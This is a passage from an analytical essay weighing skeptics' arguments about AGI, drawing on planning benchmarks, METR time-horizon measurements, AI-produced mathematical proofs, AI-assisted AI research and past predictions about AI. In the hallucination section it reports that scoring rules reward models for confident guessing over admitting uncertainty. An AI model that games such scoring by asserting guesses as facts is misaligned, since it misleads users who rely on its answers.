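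In his other experiment, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. Writing the program tests whether a model knows the method, while listing the moves tests how long it can follow the method step by step without a mistake. Getting 1,023 moves right even half the time requires an error rate below 0.07% per move, which few people would manage either. A person who needed the list would write a program, and a definition of AGI based on results would allow a machine to do the same.

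Newer models have done better on related tests. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a clear improvement on puzzles and other step-by-step problems, even when the model must answer without writing out its reasoning. Under that restriction, Astra succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person between 8 minutes and an hour. The testers had earlier expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028. Research on planning provides a closer match to one of Apple's puzzles.

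### Planning with renamed objects

Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the models they tested failed at River Crossing because the web has few examples with many pairs. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, had been making a more general version of this argument for years. He argues that language models retrieve fragments of plans from their training text and fit them together approximately instead of making plans, and that they have no dependable way to check that each action will be possible when the plan reaches it.

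His group tested this by renaming the actions in Blocks World, so that "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast", while keeping the rules the same. The new names don't affect a program that works from the rules, but a system that relies on remembered text about stacking blocks should fail. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and almost none of the renamed ones. In September 2024 the group tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the renamed ones.

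Those problems were small, with at most 5 blocks and 16 steps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set much harder ones, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. They generated 360 new problems of eight types, so no model could have seen the answers, and wrote them in a formal language that lists the possible actions, the starting situation and the goal. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. For the renamed version, the researchers replaced every name with a random string of characters. Classical planners, programs built to search for plans, worked on the same problems for up to 30 minutes each.

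| System | Solved, normal names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

The older models behaved as Kambhampati said they would, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, hardly does. It solved 34 of 45 Blocks World problems, while the best planner solved 29. Apple's version of Blocks World was harder in one way, because it required the shortest solution, while Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan.

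The model's written reasoning shows that it recognized four of the eight disguised problem types from their structure, for example by working out that a puzzle about pushing boxes on a grid must be the game Sokoban. A defender of the retrieval view could cite this to explain the model's success on disguised problems. But if the model depended on recognition, it should have lost far more problems in the four types it never identified. It lost 7 of 141 there, and a net 7 of 104 in the types it did identify.

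Other results are more mixed. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) used Kambhampati's own family of tests, including sets with disguised names. Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% without help, but GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with the paper's proposed planning method. In a planetary rover domain, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fewer than half as many problems as the best planner. All the language models use far more energy than a classical planner, which often finishes in seconds on one processor.

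Kambhampati recommends pairing a language model with a program that checks its plans, and he never claimed that machines cannot plan. His group described o1 as a new kind of model. His argument accurately described models trained only to continue text. It supports the route claim today only if the extra training that turned those models into reasoning models counts as a different route.

### Made-up facts

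Language models also state falsehoods fluently, which researchers call hallucination. In 2024 Ziwei Xu and colleagues published a proof that hallucination is unavoidable. They define it as any difference between a model's answer and the correct answer. They show that for any list of models that a computer can generate, there is a set of questions with correct answers such that every model on the list gets infinitely many of the questions wrong.

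The proof works like Turing's proof about the halting problem. It numbers the models and the questions, then defines the correct answer to question 1 as one that model 1 does not give, the correct answer to question 2 as one that neither model 1 nor model 2 gives, and so on. Model 50 is therefore wrong about question 50 and every question after it. A computer can still work out the correct answers by running the models.

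This is a valid proof of a narrow point. The "facts" are constructed only to contradict the models, so the theorem doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about medicine or history. It applies to every program, not just language models, and to people too if the brain is computable. The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination unless that is the correct answer. Xu and colleagues also give less contrived examples, such as logic problems that a model working within a time limit can't always solve, but people can't always solve those either.

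In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech gave a more useful explanation of models' factual errors. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can only know them if it has read them. The researchers proved a lower limit on the errors of a base model (one trained only to predict text) that is well calibrated. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The reasoning goes back to a method Turing used during the Second World War to estimate how much remains unseen. If many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many others that do not appear at all.

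The limit applies to a model that answers every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a table of known facts, which said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. They argue that models guess instead because of how developers test them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday scores better on average than "I don't know". They propose taking points off for errors. If a wrong answer loses three points, a model that is 75% sure has an expected score of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, so it gains by answering only when it is more than 75% sure.

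OpenAI reported that on a test of obscure facts, its o4-mini model answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined the remaining 1%. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. A test that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini higher, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

None of this rules out human-level performance, because people also misremember names, misread figures and fill gaps in their memory with plausible inventions. AGI as most people define it only has to be about as reliable as a capable person. Offices reduce human error by having someone check the work. If a clerk makes a mistake on one page in a hundred and a colleague catches nine out of ten, one page in a thousand goes out wrong. Checking works less well when the checker is a copy of the model that made the mistake, since it is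 likely to miss the same errors. A skeptic therefore has to show that the errors of AI systems are more frequent, more harmful or harder to catch than human ones. That was plainly true of the early chatbots, but it has to be measured and can change with each model.

### Do small errors add up?

LeCun has argued in talks since 2023 that small error rates are fatal in long answers. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and that the answer has *n* tokens. Then:

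chance of success = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of getting each token wrong, the chance that a 500-token answer, about a page of text, is entirely correct is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. Lawsen applies the same calculation to a 10,000-token answer. A model that gets 99.99% of tokens right would succeed 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right would almost never succeed. LeCun concluded that fixing the problem would require a major redesign of language models.

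LeCun's arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every error is permanent. Suppose instead that a system that has gone off course has a probability *r* of noticing and correcting the error at each later step. LeCun's formula is the case where *r* is zero. If *r* is higher, the share of time the system spends on course over a long task settles at *r* / (*r* + *e*), where *e* is the chance of an error at each step. With *e* = 1% and *r* = 20%, that is 95%, whether the task has 500 steps or 50,000. Without correction, the system would have a 0.7% chance of still being on course after 500 steps.

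The formula also assumes that errors come at a constant rate. If they did, the first wrong move in the Tower of Hanoi would tend to come at about the same point regardless of the number of disks. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves before its first error with 10 disks, and fewer than 50 with 12. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) still uses a compounding-error model for puzzles like Apple's, but it treats solution length as only one of three influences on difficulty, along with the number of moves available at each step and how much of the puzzle each move affects.

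Reasoning models often write that a step was wrong and go back to it, which the formula doesn't account for. But Apple's researchers found that on the hardest puzzles, the models tended to settle on an early wrong answer and use up their remaining tokens on it. Whether a model can correct itself also depends on the design of the test. In one method compared in *LEAD* (2026), the model sees only the current position, produces a single move, and then starts afresh. This keeps a long history from confusing the model, but it also leaves no record in which the model could find an earlier mistake.

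Later models have written correct solutions that would be practically impossible if LeCun's figures were right. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps. A system with a 1% chance of an uncorrected error at each step would produce a correct plan of that length about once in 35 million attempts. The plan was for an elevator problem with a lot of repetition, so it is weak evidence about varied work, but it shows that errors can accumulate much more slowly than that.

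But an agent can't undo some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file or paying the wrong supplier, even if it notices them a minute later. For work that risks such mistakes, LeCun's formula remains a reasonable guide, with *e* as the chance of an irreversible error.

### How METR measures long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has made the most systematic attempt to measure how well AI handles long tasks. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. METR therefore sorts tasks by how long they take a skilled person.

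The tasks are mostly software and research problems, and the shortest take a person about a second. METR has people with relevant expertise do them and times those who succeed. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve has the form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

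Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
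| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from a revised set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. METR corrected its calculations in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and about every four months since 2024. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's research paper, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, an ability that LeCun's formula leaves out.

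The latest values are very uncertain because METR had few tasks long enough to test these models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. She adds that METR often had to estimate how long the longest tasks would take humans without anyone having done them. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks, so the entry for Mythos Preview is only a lower limit.

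METR published a new version in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the abilities relevant to AI R&D as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that the models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

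### Why 80% horizons are so much shorter

Few employers would keep a worker who failed at half of their assignments, so METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are far shorter. Before the revision, METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes.

Some of this difference follows from arithmetic. Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens, and it gives success a half-life. If half of all attempts survive for *h* minutes, then 80% survive for *h* × (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), or about a third of *h*. For 99%, the factor is 0.0145. A system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes.

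GPT-5's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, so it did worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies. This makes sense if tasks differ in kind as well as in length. A model that lacks a skill will fail at a five-minute task that needs it but may still complete a five-hour task that doesn't.

With a constant failure rate, the ratio between the 99% and 50% horizons is fixed, so the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon but stays about six doublings behind it. At one doubling every four months, that is a delay of about two years. This gap is a reason for near-term skeptics to distrust a 50% figure, but it offers little support for the claim that AGI is unlikely within a century.

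### What human time leaves out

Skeptics have also criticized the measure itself. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into the tasks but calls the premise flawed, because the time a person needs for a task is a strange measure of how hard it is for a machine. One of METR's tasks, a payment system with awkward rules about currencies and time zones, takes an expert almost 24 hours, but models at the time had trouble circling the r's in "strawberry", which takes a person seconds.

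In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, letting the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet took place in that easier range. The growth since then has been beyond it and is therefore more impressive.

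Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with allowances for small samples and failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The rerun could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

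In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are too unlike real work to be very informative. He cites differences that METR itself lists: software can score every task automatically, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom limited, and few tasks punish a single mistake. The lack of punishment for single mistakes matters most for the argument about compounding errors, because it favors a system that blunders and then recovers.

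OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique of METR-based forecasts, Naam uses internal company data like these to calculate the 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. The result is about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for faulty tasks and tools, and about 9 minutes for Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's results are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

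Part of this gap comes from different baselines for human working time. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the problem, and by Naam's account a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. The remaining factor of three or four probably reflects how messy real work is. The comparison is rough because the companies' figures are estimates, not results from controlled tests.

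OpenAI's results do not fit a constant failure rate either. If agents succeed at 46% of three-hour tasks, a constant rate would give them 21% of six-hour tasks and an 80% horizon of about 52 minutes. They did better than that on long tasks, succeeding at 35% of the six-hour ones, but worse on short tasks, with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes by Naam's estimate. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a model but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. Their failures seem to depend at least as much on what a task requires as on how long it lasts, and better error correction alone would not solve that.

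## Original ideas and open-ended research

METR and OpenAI tested agents on tasks that somebody had already set. Researchers also have to decide what to work on, and sometimes they need a new idea. Yann LeCun denies that language models can supply one. According to Xataka, he said on the Big Technology Podcast that a chatbot may feel like an expert with a doctorate but is a system with a gigantic memory that does not invent new solutions. In 2023 Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why language models had not made even one new connection between known facts that led to a discovery. Patel said that a moderately intelligent person who had memorized as much would notice, for example, that two known facts together suggest a cure for a disease.

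Both remarks rest on the argument that science advances through ideas not found in any existing text, whereas training on text teaches a model only to reproduce and rearrange what that text contains. LeCun uses this argument to support the route claim.

Originality covers at least three abilities: solving a hard problem someone else posed, choosing a problem worth solving, and forming a new concept that lets people ask questions they could not ask before. A system could have the first without the other two.

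### Problems that somebody has posed

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, consists of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. On Tier 4, its hardest level, the best model scored about 5% in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, on 43 problems that Epoch had corrected after finding many errors in the benchmark. The scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections cannot explain a rise of that size. Still, the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so the scores do not measure the ability to solve open problems.

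Early in 2026, a group of mathematicians tested AI models on ten questions from their own research whose solutions they had not published. Scientific American called the results lukewarm, though one mathematician said colleagues were in shock that models could solve any. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the company found the disproof while evaluating the model. The problem had been open, so the model could not have remembered a solution.

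Larger claims followed in the autumn, most of them with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps. Lean checks the proof only against the exact statement someone typed in, so people still have to confirm that the statement matches the intended claim.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge made with Claude has had the most thorough check. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, and the proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the specialists who certified the proof ran the code through several independent checkers and confirmed that it states the hypothesis correctly. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta,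 2026) reports that one team has since compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines and also calls it correct.

The Navier-Stokes problem is whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases can break down, with the speed growing to infinity, when the flow starts out smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that they can. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it under mathematicians' direction, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The proof relies on an outside force that stirs the fluid, which the official wording of the problem allows. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, said the problem had "apparently been settled", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

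A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen then found that the Lean code does not match the written paper. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution. The mismatch therefore probably does not invalidate the result. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a stronger proof that needs no outside force. Nobody can fully check it until they release a missing data file.

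The 722 manuscripts on 372 problems that OpenAI released on October 6 vary much more in quality. The company withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and it revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

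A list of successes does not show how often a model succeeds. OpenAI says its model failed on thousands of other problems, and Sutherland thinks the company should publish those too. Epoch AI measured a success rate by giving Astra 68 open Erdős problems and a fixed budget. Astra solved 2, or about 3%. At that rate, a model given 10,000 problems would still produce a list of about 300 solved ones.

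Even a low rate refutes LeCun's statement if we take it literally, because a model cannot retrieve a proof that nobody has written. He could answer that these systems had extra training and tools, so they are not the plain language models he had in mind. He could also say that they only combine old ideas in new ways, but that claim is weaker and harder to test.

### Choosing what to work on

Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect OpenAI's model posed some of its problems itself, because they doubt anyone at the company would have thought of questions so specialized or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not reply when asked about this. If the suspicion is right, the model can generate new questions, but that is easier than generating good ones. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College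 London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae.

The Live Science opinion piece *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* argues that this kind of judgment will become the scarce skill in mathematics. A machine could produce hundreds of thousands of variations on a theorem, most of which might lead nowhere.

Some evidence suggests that models have a little of this judgment. Before the full proof, Claude found a smaller result about the zeta function, the function that the Riemann hypothesis describes. Anthropic says the result was an unintended by-product of a request to settle the hypothesis. Claude offered to write it up and recommended that a number theorist check it. Recognizing that a failed attempt contains something publishable is part of a researcher's job, though Anthropic's mathematicians still had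 to work out how the result related to earlier research.

The most direct test of open-ended research is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

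Two cases are a very small sample, and the judges may have favored their own approach. But they knew the questions better than anyone else, so they were well placed to spot a badly chosen experiment. Newer models may do better. Claude Fable 5.2 impressed Ethan Mollick with its paper on a question it chose itself, but that was one reader's opinion of one paper.

### Forming new concepts

Mathematicians use the term "theory building" for developing the concepts that explain why a statement is true. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* gives the example of a calculator, which could not subtract three from two until somebody developed the concept of negative numbers.

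The Riemann hypothesis is a good test of this ability because mathematicians had said beforehand what they thought a proof would take. In March 2026, Terence Tao of UCLA told Patel that mathematicians were "pretty sure" it would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

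Nobody yet knows which of these Claude's proof contains, if either. Alpöge has not released the version in ordinary language, which runs to more than a quarter of a million pages. One expert told *Transformation*, a weekly column in Quanta Magazine, that Alpöge's short outline of the argument "reads like it was written by an insane person" and deserves attention only because of the Lean code. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that at first glance the proof uses "completely different ingredients" from an earlier AI result on the same subject. His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to say how much of the proof is theory building and how much relies on existing techniques.

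The AI proofs that people have managed to follow rely heavily on existing ideas. The earlier result Keating had in mind was OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis because it keeps the zeta function's important zeros inside a strip instead of on a single line. Experts have worked through that proof, and one called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Keating says it uses many things that people had toyed with but lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. In *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, kwnorton notes that techniques developed by Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł contributed to it.

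OpenAI also has a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic particles, is mathematically sound. It builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. In August, OpenAI had published ten results on problems that it said had seen no progress for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing those papers.

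These cases support the weaker version of LeCun's claim, but they also meet Patel's request for new connections between known facts. Most human research also makes connections of this kind, and very few capable people ever develop a new theory. A definition of AGI that requires only the abilities of capable humans therefore doesn't require the ability to develop new theories, although a machine that had to replace all of science might need it.

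It is also hard to separate a model's ideas from those of the people who work with it. According to Quanta Magazine, the Riemann proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. Alpöge wrote, however, that Claude far outpaced him near the end. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof drew on drafts that he and Alpöge had kept in the company's coding tool. OpenAI denies that it did.

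A similar dispute arose in biology. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have done useful analysis, but the case is weak evidence that it had an original idea.

There are far fewer examples to judge by outside mathematics and programming. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. This is plausible partly because computers can check proofs, which gives developers an endless supply of reliable practice material, while no program can check whether a research question was worth asking.

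### AI research done by AI

Of the abilities skeptics say AI lacks, the ability to do research matters most for predicting when AGI will arrive, because AI systems that could do AI research would speed up work on the other gaps. If human researchers would need 40 years to solve continual learning and give robots a good sense of touch, the same work would take eight years at five times the speed. If AI never becomes good at research, the gaps will close at a human pace, and a late arrival is more plausible.

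AI already does some of this work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects several measures of how much, and the table also includes OpenAI's own figures for success on real research tasks.

| What was measured | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Anthropic | under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
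| Share of Anthropic's new code that Claude wrote | Anthropic | over 90% in November 2026 |
| Agents' work for each day of human work in OpenAI's research organization | OpenAI | 5.7 workdays |
| Success on OpenAI research tasks of four to eight hours | OpenAI | 13% in March 2026, 35% in October |
| Pace at which Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks | METR | about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025 |

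The first three rows show how much work agents do, not how much they achieve. If most of the 5.7 workdays went into failed attempts, they could be worth less than one day of a person's time. Anthropic also used its own models to judge which work Claude had led.

The success rates are more informative, though people have interpreted OpenAI's data differently. In September, Ramez Naam judged that performance on the company's real research tasks had stayed flat. The figures through October show a clear rise, so his interpretation is out of date if they cover the same kind of task. However, OpenAI set the tasks and estimated the results itself.

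METR's estimate is the best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, because it concerns results and comes from outside Anthropic. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR thinks that AI systems inside Anthropic are probably contributing to the faster pace. More chips and staff could also have contributed, and the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, the kind models do best.

The main evidence against a much larger speedup is that people still set the direction of research and make the important decisions. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much this matters. If people must still do a share *h* of the work at the old pace, and machines do the rest *s* times faster, then:

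overall speedup = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*)

However fast the machines become, the speedup can't exceed fivefold if *h* is 20%, or fiftyfold if *h* is 2%. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. In one of its projects, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful part left to a human was choosing the direction. The size of any further speedup therefore depends heavily on whether models learn to choose good problems, the ability they have shown least. It also depends on work that can't be hurried much, such as building data centers and collecting data from robots.

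Even a modest speedup in research would matter over a century. Rodney Brooks's even-odds date of 2200 is 174 years away. If he assumed research would continue at today's pace, doubling that pace would move the date to 2113, which is within a century.

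## How past claims about what AI cannot do have turned out

Skeptics have made claims about what machines cannot do since at least the 1960s, and many of those claims can now be checked. The table lists well-known ones, followed by three forecasts from optimists. Several rows draw on the blogger Scott Alexander. He retested questions that Gary Marcus had used against early language models in *My Bet*, and reported the result of a wager about image generators in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. Brooks (2026) graded his own forecasts in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

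| Date | Who | Claim | What happened | Years until the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Hubert Dreyfus | No chess program can play even amateur chess | A program beat Dreyfus in 1967, and another beat the world champion in 1997 | 2 and 32 |
| 2011 | Hector Levesque | A program that passes the Winograd test is very probably thinking | Language models passed 90% by 2019 | 8 |
| January 2018 | Rodney Brooks | No driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | Waymo served 5 major cities in 2025 | Holding after 8 |
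| January 2018 | Rodney Brooks | No robot that physically helps the elderly with several tasks before 2028 | Nobody has reliably demonstrated even one of the tasks | Holding after 8 |
| January 2020 | Gary Marcus | GPT-2 is "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches" | A later GPT-3 answered 5 to 7 of 9 failed questions | 2.4 |
| August 2020 | Marcus and Ernest Davis | GPT-3's "comprehension of the world is often seriously off" | A later version scored 4.5 out of 6 on failed questions | 1.8 |
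| January 2022 | Yann LeCun | No model trained only on text will learn that an object on a table moves when the table does | Chatbots gave the right answer | About 1 |
| June 2022 | Vitor, a blog commenter | Getting image prompts exactly right "seems AI-complete to me" | GPT-4o drew all five test scenes | 3 |
| 1965 | Herbert Simon | Within 20 years, machines will be able to do any work a man can do | They could not by 1985 | Unfulfilled after 61 |
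| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton | Within five years, deep learning will do better than radiologists | Hospitals still rely on radiologists | Missed in 2021 |
| 2024 | Elon Musk | AI will be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | It was not | Missed in 2025 |

### Claims that newer systems overturned

Dreyfus later insisted that he had been describing the chess programs of 1965, not making a prediction. His critics took his claim as a prediction and enjoyed his defeat by Mac Hack, an MIT program. The optimists had been much further off. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years.

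The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed Winograd schemas as a test that a program could not pass by spotting word patterns. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," for example, the program has to say what "it" refers to, and the answer changes if "small" replaces "big". Language models with extra training on such sentences did very well by 2019. Most researchers decided that the test was easier than Levesque had supposed, and few concluded that the models were thinking. Two of the test's other designers later wrote a review with Marcus that treats the test as beaten.

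Marcus's own questions were about everyday facts. When he wrote that someone had put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. He concluded that training on huge amounts of text had produced only superficial and unreliable knowledge. In June 2022 Alexander put the same questions to a newer version of GPT-3, which correctly answered that there were three trophies but said a third of the water would stay in a broken bottle. He also tried similar questions, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's examples, and found no sign that it had.

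So those failures did not show that language models had reached their limit. Alexander adds that this doesn't prove Marcus wrong about intelligence, because somebody could have kept fixing the flaws of ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, without making it intelligent. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus says he stands by his objection that language models lack robust world models, and that it was never about arithmetic.

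LeCun's claim about the table was riskier, because it covered every text-trained model of any size. He made it on a podcast, so later models may have been trained on a transcript containing the answer, but they can also answer many variations of the question. In the same interview, *Yann LeCun* on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said the most intelligent AI systems had less common sense than a house cat. That claim has lasted longer, partly because there is no agreed test for it.

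The bet on image generators is the clearest case because the two sides agreed on the terms beforehand. In 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 often drew the right objects in the wrong arrangement. For example, it put lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. Alexander expected a few months of research to solve this. Vitor thought it would take a real internal world model and called the problem AI-complete, meaning as hard as building AGI. They bet $100 on five prompts. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, the best model could draw three of the five scenes correctly in every detail, with ten attempts at each.

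DALL-E 2 got none of the five scenes right. After three months, Alexander declared victory using Google's Imagen, but professional data labelers judged only one scene correct. DALL-E 3 got two right in January 2024. On June 1, 2025, GPT-4o got all five right on its first try, and the agreed judge, the pseudonymous writer Gwern, ruled for Alexander.

Vitor lost, but it took nearly three years rather than "a few months". Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) were also too optimistic, putting the chance of a win during 2023 at 90%.

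### Brooks's scorecard

On January 1, 2018, Rodney Brooks published predictions with dates about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Many readers in 2018 found him very pessimistic. In January 2026, Brooks judged that his predictions had held up well, although he had been a little too optimistic overall.

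In August 2026 he graded seven more predictions before their dates and left 19 open, including five that he doesn't expect to see fulfilled before 2050. He counts his prediction about taxis in 50 cities as correct because Waymo, which planned to reach ten cities in 2026, would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. He had also said that electric cars would not make up 30% of US car sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was under 8.5%. His prediction that no robot would carry packages from a van into a house before 2028 also looks likely to hold.

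Brooks correctly predicted that a new "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published the key paper, but he had no idea that it would be large language models. He also failed to foresee that launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would grow by 38% a year for eight years. Other developments have been slower than he expected. He thought space tourists would be making suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026. He also predicted that some city would reserve an area for driverless cars by 2031, but he now doubts that prediction.

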